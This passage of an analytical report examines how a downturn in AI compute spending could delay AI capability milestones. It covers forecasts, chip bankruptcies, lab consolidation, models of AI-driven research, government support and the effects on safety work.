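*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives the most explicit projection. It starts from OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, under which the company's computing power grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. With that slowdown, it would be 2033 instead of 2029 before AI systems succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a month. Reaching 80% reliability on the same tasks would take seven years longer than the past trend suggests.

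In another version of the note's model, better methods depend on researchers as well as on compute. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is larger for a severe slowdown. With the note's values, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 1.4 times a year would turn a three-year wait into about ten years, compared with 14 in the simpler model. But that assumes labs would keep expanding their staff by 60% a year, which is doubtful in a downturn.

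The delays are longer in another variant, which assumes diminishing returns to compute. Within the two model families in the note, extra compute seemed to lengthen time horizons slightly less at the top end. If that pattern is real, AI would reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

The projected dates now look too late. They assume that time horizons double every seven months, but the recent pace has been closer to every four months. OpenAI's expected spending has also risen since the projections were made. The projected delays are more useful, but they are for slower growth in compute spending at one company. An actual fall in spending would probably cause longer delays.

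Epoch AI has published arguments both for and against a slowdown in compute growth this decade. *AI 2030* concludes that current trends in compute, investment and power can probably continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects growth to slow sooner. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the result. Investors also want to see how one generation of models sells before they pay for a much larger one. On this argument, compute growth would slow even without a financial shock.

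In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He argues that the returns to compute are poor, and told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. He also thinks that recent training methods help mainly with tasks whose answers a computer can check, so test scores may overstate progress on other work.

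If better methods count as extra compute, a million-fold increase takes about five years when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and nearly ten when it grows 4.2-fold. However, halving this error may not halve the number of mistakes in practical tasks. Time horizons have grown exponentially despite the poor returns Ord describes.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of GDP. Each year, better methods would multiply effective compute by three and better hardware by 1.4, so it would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. These are the same growth rates that lengthened a three-year wait to 5.7 years. Such growth would be very fast by most standards, but only about half the pace of recent years.

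*Slowdown After 2028* is much more pessimistic and forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly, starting between 2027 and 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. This estimate covers only training compute. If methods kept improving threefold a year while compute growth slowed by the same proportion from fivefold a year, six years of growth in effective compute at the earlier rate would take only 10 or 11 years.

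Forecasts of when AI will automate its own development are harder to use here. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the same model. Its date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly AI takes over research tasks. Neither forecast estimates how long a spending downturn would delay automation.

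| Source | What it assumes about compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | OpenAI's 2025 projection, with slower growth from about 2028 | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029; at 80%, seven years late |
| The same, with diminishing returns | As above | Week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 | Six years of scaling takes 20 to 25 |
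| *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* | Investment stays constant as a share of GDP | Effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years |
| Toby Ord | Poor returns to further scaling | Noticeable slowing from 2027, with no estimate of the delay |
| Epoch AI on lead times | Each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time | Slower AI progress, without a date |
| Epoch AI on 2030 | Current trends continue | No slowdown before 2030 in the main case |
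| AI Futures Project | No separate case for a downturn | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model |
| METR | No separate case for a downturn | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 |

Only the first two rows estimate the delay in AI capabilities that slower compute growth would cause, and both come from the same model. That model assumes that progress in methods depends heavily on compute, so its delays are nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

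### Why a slowdown spreads out the dates

A slowdown in compute delays distant milestones more than near ones, and it doesn't delay any that AI reaches before the slowdown takes effect. Suppose chips already on order keep progress at its old pace for one year, and then growth in training compute falls from 5 times a year to 1.4 times. The table shows when four milestones would arrive, assuming efficiency was improving threefold a year before the slowdown.

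| Arrival at the old pace | Arrival if efficiency gains continue | Arrival if efficiency gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 4 years | 6.7 years | 10.2 years |
| 8 years | 14.2 years | 22.4 years |

Month-long tasks may be among the milestones that a spending downturn would not delay. If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 and horizons kept doubling every four months, AI would reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a month of work, or about 167 hours, in the spring of 2027. A spending cut early that year would barely have begun to affect the labs' computing power by then. That date is very uncertain because METR doubts measurements above 16 hours.

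*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds that a slowdown delays AI capabilities more at 80% reliability than at 50%. AI systems can complete much longer tasks at 50% reliability than at 80%, so for tasks of any given length, they reach 50% first. More of the progress they need to reach 50% therefore happens while compute is still growing quickly. The longer delay at 80% matters more for a business that can't tolerate failure half the time.

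The same effect widens the range of dates that a careful forecaster should give. If someone thought a milestone was one to four years away at the old pace, the range after the slowdown is one to 6.7 years, assuming efficiency gains continue. The early end stays the same because AI might still reach the milestone before chips run short. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project similarly said that its own forecasts spread over more years at the late end because compute and the number of researchers will both be growing more slowly by then.

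Uncertainty about whether a downturn will happen further widens the range of possible arrival dates. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace, and there is a 30% chance of the slowdown in the table, with efficiency gains continuing. The milestone then has a 70% chance of arriving in four years and a 30% chance of arriving in 6.7. The average wait rises by about ten months, to 4.8 years, but the median stays at four. A forecaster who gives only a median date could therefore account for the risk of a downturn without changing the forecast.

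## What could soften or deepen the effect of a downturn on AI progress?

The delay estimates so far model a change in the supply of compute but hold most people's behaviour fixed. In a real downturn, companies, lenders and governments would react, and some of their reactions would soften the effect on AI progress while others would worsen it. The biggest unknown is how much AI research will be automated by then.

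### When a chip owner goes bankrupt

If a neocloud fails, its chips pass to a new owner who has paid less for them and can rent them out more cheaply. "The assets don't go away," Mark McDonald of Gartner told Kulp, in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*

Suppose a company buys chips for $2 billion that last five years and cost $200 million a year to run. By the return test used earlier, it must collect about $730 million a year in rent to earn 10% a year. If the company fails after two years and a buyer pays $800 million for the chips, the buyer needs only about $520 million a year over the remaining three years to earn the same return. If competition forces the buyer to pass the whole saving on to customers, a lab with a fixed budget can rent 40% more computing power.

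However, a seized cluster may be worth much less than its chips. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) reports that a 2025 loan agreement lets xAI's lenders take over its Colossus data centre if xAI defaults, and rent it to other AI companies. She argues that the data centre's value depends on keeping the staff who know how to run it. About 9% of data-centre chips fail each year, so a cluster that nobody repaired would lose about a quarter of its chips in three years.

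Bankruptcies make compute cheap only if demand has fallen. Greg Clark of the IT company GDT told Kulp that replacement capacity is currently very hard to find. While that shortage lasts, a failed neocloud's chips will probably rent for about as much as before.

A failed neocloud's power connection may be worth more than its chips. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects companies with strong credit to buy failed neoclouds mainly for their powered sites. Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips sitting in warehouses, partly for lack of power, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. If Amazon bought a half-empty site with a working power connection, it could switch on some of those chips, so a bankruptcy could increase the computing power in use.

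### Fewer labs with more chips each

Industry executives expect only seven to ten of the hundreds of neoclouds to survive, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, expects almost every AI market to narrow to two main companies.

A downturn that left computing power in fewer labs could help the most advanced models, because the size of the largest training run depends on how much one lab has, not on the world total. If OpenAI had failed at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each taken half of its chips, DeepMind's compute would have grown by 55% and Anthropic's by 73%, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

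When training compute grows fivefold a year, a 73% increase equals only about four months of growth, and it happens only once. The two labs would probably also take on many of OpenAI's customers, who were using about half of its compute.

Fewer labs would also try fewer ideas. Some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to get the same result, as described earlier. A merger could spread the better methods, but they could be lost if the lab that has them runs out of money.

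### Research aimed at smaller budgets

Labs that can't afford larger training runs have more reason to look for methods that work well in small ones. Whether they would find enough such methods depends partly on why past methods worked best at large scale.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the pessimistic case with a simple equation:

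capability = min(A, T) × T

A stands for the quality of the methods and T for training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A to 20 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. Doubling T as well raises capability to 400. If AI worked like this, progress would eventually stop once compute stopped growing, even if the methods kept improving.

The same paper offers a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger ones. They had little reason to look for methods that need less compute, but a long shortage would give them one. University researchers already do this to some extent, but no leading lab has yet had to do it for years on end, so nobody knows how much such methods would yield.

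### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power, which is close to what a long slump would bring. In their model, better AI systems make research more productive, research produces more efficient methods, and those methods make the next systems better. The loop sustains itself if:

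r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort. The paper sets it at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index. The term c is the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds to the index, about 6.5. The term e is the proportional rise in research effort when an extra point makes research more productive, and it must exceed 0.15, or about 15% per point.

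The paper estimates that the real figure is about 9% a point, and considers even that very likely too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

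At 9%, the left side of the condition is a little under 0.6, so each improvement leads to another that is a little under 0.6 times as large. Adding these up, as with the spending cuts earlier, gives a total more than twice the first improvement. AI help therefore increases what extra people and chips achieve, but it can't keep progress accelerating if the numbers of people and chips stop growing.

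This conclusion could easily be wrong. In a July note about the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With r at 1.9 and the other values unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, which AI systems would already have passed. The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more than that per point.

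Even so, AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They looked at how four AI companies adjusted their mix of staff and compute as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is zero if extra labour is useless without extra compute, and above 1 if one can largely replace the other.

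Two versions of the model give opposite answers about whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. The first counts all research compute equally and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimates an elasticity of about zero. If a lab got ten times as many AI researchers but no more compute, and labour and compute started out equally important, research effort would rise about 4.6-fold in the first version and not at all in the second.

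The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI suggests that experiments and unreleased models used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck "mixed". A slump would at least keep the bottleneck from getting worse, because full-scale experiments stop needing more compute when the largest models stop growing.

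AI systems that do research also need compute to run. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If 1,000 researchers each spent that much every day, they would spend about $220 million a year. That is far less than the roughly $9 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2025, so a lab short of money would have little reason to cut this spending first.

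But spending more on AI systems that do research may not achieve much yet. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that the AI models made only small contributions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such systems to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit.

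More capable AI systems may soften the effect of a downturn by doing research themselves. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of millions of these researchers. The lab wouldn't need new chips to do this, so a downturn wouldn't prevent it.

### Governments and China

Governments could replace some of the missing private money. In July 2026 the US government approved a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 power-line projects in Texas, where data centres are driving up electricity demand (Patteson 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). The loan is less than half a percent of what the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. If their spending fell by a third, governments would have to provide about $250 billion a year to make up the difference.

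Governments can also help AI companies in less visible ways. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bill the Senate passed in November amounts to a "covert bailout" because it would make data centres easier to build without promising them public money. They also count government contracts and looser rules on data-centre debt as support. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that AI companies would seek more defence work after a crash. That work would bring in revenue but might direct research towards weapons and intelligence tools.

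Opposition to such help comes from both left and right. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz argues from the right that national security shouldn't excuse companies that borrowed too much. Some states are reconsidering the support they already give. Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar* reports that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion over two years, almost exactly the size of the federal loan, and that a majority of state senators back a bill to repeal it. Virginia's auditor found that a similar exemption returns only 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar it costs.

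China might keep investing while American companies cut back. Chatham House argues that state money and subsidies partly protect Chinese developers from a financial shock, and that they could win customers with cheaper models. Its case for a crash rests partly on a supposed plateau in language models, which looks weak after the progress of 2026, but its argument about Chinese funding doesn't depend on that plateau.

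This would do more to spread existing capabilities than to advance the frontier. Chatham House says Chinese developers concentrate on gradual improvements and small, inexpensive models. They also have limited access to advanced chips. An American slump might leave more chips for sale to them, but Chatham House thinks Washington could respond with new export controls.

### What could make a slowdown last

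A downturn lasts longer if investors stay away after the original problem has passed, as they did from British railways in the 1850s. Cunningham and colleagues note that money raised on investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, covers most of what labs spend. Better models normally attract more investment, which buys compute for still better models. If better models no longer attract investment, this cycle stops even when research is going well. Anthropic can nearly cover its spending with revenue from customers, so it would suffer less than OpenAI.

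Chip makers could prolong the slowdown by cancelling new factories. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on years of construction and manufacturing. Suppose a factory takes three years to build and its owner postpones the start from 2027 to 2029. It would open in 2032 instead of 2030, so AI companies that have money again in 2029 would wait three years for its chips. The effect would be small at first, because a slump leaves existing factories with spare capacity. Nvidia's latest revenue forecast gives little sign of such cuts yet.

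Research could also lose compute to paying customers, as in the earlier example of a lab whose customers' needs doubled. Revenue from new customers can pay for more chips, so research would suffer most at a lab with many free users or low prices. Chatham House expects companies to raise prices, which would protect research but slow the spread of AI.

Chatham House also expects companies to lay off highly skilled staff. Cunningham and colleagues use an input's share of costs as a rough measure of how much research depends on it. In one estimate they cite, salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models, so a lab that lost a fifth of its researchers would lose about 7% of its research effort. Losing a few exceptional people could do more damage than that average suggests. But many of the researchers who left would join competitors and take useful knowledge with them, so the industry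 would lose less than the lab.

### What would happen to safety work?

Slower progress would give researchers and governments more time to deal with the dangers of AI. Chan and colleagues worry that very rapid progress would leave society too little time to adapt or build safeguards. They want governments to start collecting data on how far companies have automated their research, and to prepare responses. An extra year would help with that if governments still considered the matter urgent after a crash.

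*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay on an online forum, argues that campaigners should press for restrictions while the industry is weak rather than wait until it has more autonomous AI. A commenter objected that the essay doesn't explain how.

So far, weakness in the market has not led to stricter rules in the United States. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report that the White House gave the industry more regulatory relief in November 2026, while investors were selling AI shares. On 12 November it urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Both writers are critics of the administration, and the link they draw between the sell-off and the policy is an interpretation. The policy may have had other causes. Still, a government worried about an important industry may protect it instead of restraining it.

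A downturn could also reduce funding for AI safety. A charity whose main donor holds AI shares would lose income just as labs were looking for savings. A lab struggling to meet its take-or-pay contracts would also find it harder to delay a profitable model for more testing.

Using AI to do more of the research is the most promising substitute for missing chips, but it could make problems harder to catch. Chan and colleagues warn that people may lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems as AI systems take over research. A lab that replaced researchers with AI would also be cutting its human oversight. A downturn could therefore slow AI progress and still make a given level of capability more dangerous when it arrives.

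### A one-year pause and a five-year slump

Suppose AI spending would otherwise grow by 30% a year. In the earlier model of the compute stock, one year without spending growth leaves the stock only about five months behind, because each dollar keeps buying more computing power. If spending instead halves and stays at that level for five years, the stock ends up more than two and a half years behind.

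Labs could cover much of a five-month gap with quick measures, such as renting a failed neocloud's chips or giving the largest training run a bigger share of the chips they already have. A pause that short would hardly change the direction of research, and would affect later chip supply only if manufacturers mistook it for a slump and cancelled factories. It would also give safety researchers very little extra time.

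In a five-year slump, mergers and cheap chips would help mainly in the first year or two. After that, progress would depend on whether researchers found methods suited to smaller budgets, and on whether chip makers and investors had given up. AI-driven research would matter most, because five years is long enough for it to change a great deal. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, when a slump that began in 2027 would still have more than three years left.
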